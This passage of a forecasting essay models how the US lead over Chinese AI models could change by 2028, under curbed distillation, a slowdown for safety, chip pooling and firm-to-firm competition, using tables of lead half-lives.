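| 24 months | 5.8 months | 16.4 months | 23.1 months |

A lead that starts at three months shrinks in the cases below 2.9 months, holds roughly steady in the two cases at 2.9, and widens in the rest. The lead never reaches zero, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that extend the present trend until the follower overtakes the leader. Extending the trend on the Artificial Analysis index shows Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, while extending it on Epoch's index shows no crossover.

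In the table, being ahead does not make the leader faster, so none of these leads grows without limit. Suppose instead that AI takes over the research and each unit of the logarithmic gap adds 0.7 a year to the speed difference, as might happen if the process strongly reinforces itself. A leader that starts 1.9 times as fast still settles at 1.6 times the follower's capability if the half-life is three months, and at 4.2 times if it is six months. If the half-life is a year or more, the lead grows without limit.

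The record since 2024 shows no clear trend in the lag, and Epoch thought in April that the capability gap had not changed much. If the gap has settled at three months, a leader 1.9 times as fast implies a half-life of 4.4 months, much shorter than the one to three years typical of industrial innovations. But a leader only 1.2 times as fast implies a half-life of about a year. We cannot tell from a steady lag whether followers copy quickly or are nearly as fast on their own, and the two explanations have very different consequences once something changes.

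### If the leaders curtail distillation

Better detection, identity checks and legal penalties could all reduce distillation. Nobody knows what share of catch-up comes from distillation, so the table shows what would happen by December 2028 if American developers removed different shares at once. It holds the leader at 1.9 times the follower's speed and gives results for a starting lead of three months, which counts only released models, and of six and a half months, which allows for internal ones.

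| Share of catch-up removed | Lead if it starts at 3 months | Lead if it starts at 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 25% | 3.9 months | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 10.3 months |
| 75% | 8.5 months | 13.4 months |
| All | 14.4 months | 17.9 months |

Anthropic's *2028* describes a future in which the United States tightens chip controls, disrupts distillation, and in 2028 has a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. If capability doubles every four months, that lead would make American models 8 to 64 times as capable as Chinese ones. Judging by the table, even a 12-month lead looks hard to reach. Starting from a three-month lead, the leaders would have to stop nearly all catch-up, including through staff moves, published research and rediscovery as well as distillation. Starting from a lead of six and a half months, they would have to stop well over half of it.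 Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, since they would hold back its competitors.

Self-improving AI could make the scenario more plausible. With the same feedback of 0.7 per year starting now, a three-month lead would grow by the end of 2028 to the equivalent of 4.6 months of progress at today's pace if nobody limited catch-up, 11 months if developers removed half of it, and 19 months if they removed three-quarters. In that last case the lead would also run away. Feedback and secrecy together could produce the lead Anthropic describes, although feedback adds little by itself while followers learn this quickly, and secrecy without feedback takes years to work.

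Its other scenario, in which Chinese models stay a few months behind, requires less to change. Others expect convergence. A report from JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre, for example, says that China will develop technology comparable to the latest American models, but this could be true even if China remained a few months behind. A US lead of roughly four to ten months at the end of 2028 seems more likely than either parity or a lead of more than a year.

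### If the leader slows down

Several AI executives have called for slower progress so that safety research can catch up. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" The answer depends on how much of the follower's progress is its own. The next table lists three explanations that fit a steady three-month lag and what each implies.

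| Leader's normal speed relative to the follower's own | Half-life that fits a three-month lag | Slowest pace that keeps the leader ahead | Follower draws level if the leader halves its pace | Follower draws level if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12.5 months | 83% of normal | After 7 months | After 3.3 months |
| 1.9 times | 4.4 months | 53% of normal | After 19 months | After 4.1 months |
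| 3 times | 3.1 months | 33% of normal | Never | After 4.9 months |

If the leader stopped completely, it would lose its position within about five months in all three cases. At half speed, it would keep its lead only if the follower depended heavily on it. *America First* points to a tension between two common claims, that China would overtake a slower United States and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If Chinese progress came entirely from copying, it would slow down when American progress did. The table shows how both claims can be partly true, since a follower may depend on the leader to stay close and still progress fast enough on its own to pass a leader that has stopped.

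Parrack thinks the United States can slow down and keep its lead because its main advantage is computing power rather than a few months of research. He suggests that it could use twice as much computing power on research as China, which would still let its lead grow, and use the rest for safety, security and other work. By his own conversion, though, twice the computing power makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. With a half-life of 4.4 months, the lead would shrink from three months to just under two. His plan needs much better security to work as he describes, and he says the lead is an illusion if China can steal or copy it overnight. Slowing down would give developers time to improve that security.

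He also points out that a steadier pace may cost less than it seems, because accidents have already cost OpenAI weeks to months.

### Firm against firm

No company is close to an unassailable lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found that OpenAI and Anthropic had followed nearly the same path on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch's index, Anthropic was improving by 18 to 25 points a year and OpenAI by 14, but the 25-point figure relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview. A leader 10 percent faster than its nearest rival would settle about two weeks ahead if its lead had a half-life of 4.4 months, and about seven weeks ahead if the half-life were a year. American rivals can also hire the leader's staff and compete for the same chips.

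Securing the supply of chips is the most likely way for one company to pull far ahead of its rivals. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says that chip production now limits how fast the industry can expand, and that new factories take years to build. A company that had already reserved much of the supply could therefore hold its rivals back even if they could afford to match its spending. If it became three times as fast as them and kept its best models to itself, so that the half-life rose to a year, its lead would settle at nearly a year. No company had such an advantage over all its American rivals in December 2026.

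### State against state

The balance between states depends on how far each one pools its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to stay only three to six months behind, even though it estimates that the United States has five times as much computing power, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. It puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. By Parrack's figures, three or four Chinese developers working together would have about as much computing power as one leading American lab. A national project could therefore erase any one American company's speed advantage.

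If the United States also pooled its chips, its nine-to-one advantage would make its research about three times as fast as China's. At the present rate of catch-up, its lead would settle at only about four months. If it also cut that rate by three-quarters, the lead would settle at about 17 months.

China may not want such a contest. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than reach AGI. That makes a pooled Chinese project less likely, but it also means China could gain more from a slightly weaker model by using it more widely.

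A country with equally good models but nine times the chips could run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack adds that if China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. Over the next few years, this difference in quantity is a more dependable American advantage than a three-month lead in model quality, because rivals cannot acquire it through leaks or distillation.

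Computing power devoted to a single project matters more than any other input. It sets how fast a follower could advance alone, how quickly the follower can turn a copied method into a working model, and how many AI researchers a leader can run once AI does the research. But followers learn so quickly that, with a 4.4-month half-life, even an infinitely faster leader would settle only about six months ahead. A large computing advantage becomes dangerous when the leader can also stop its rivals from learning.
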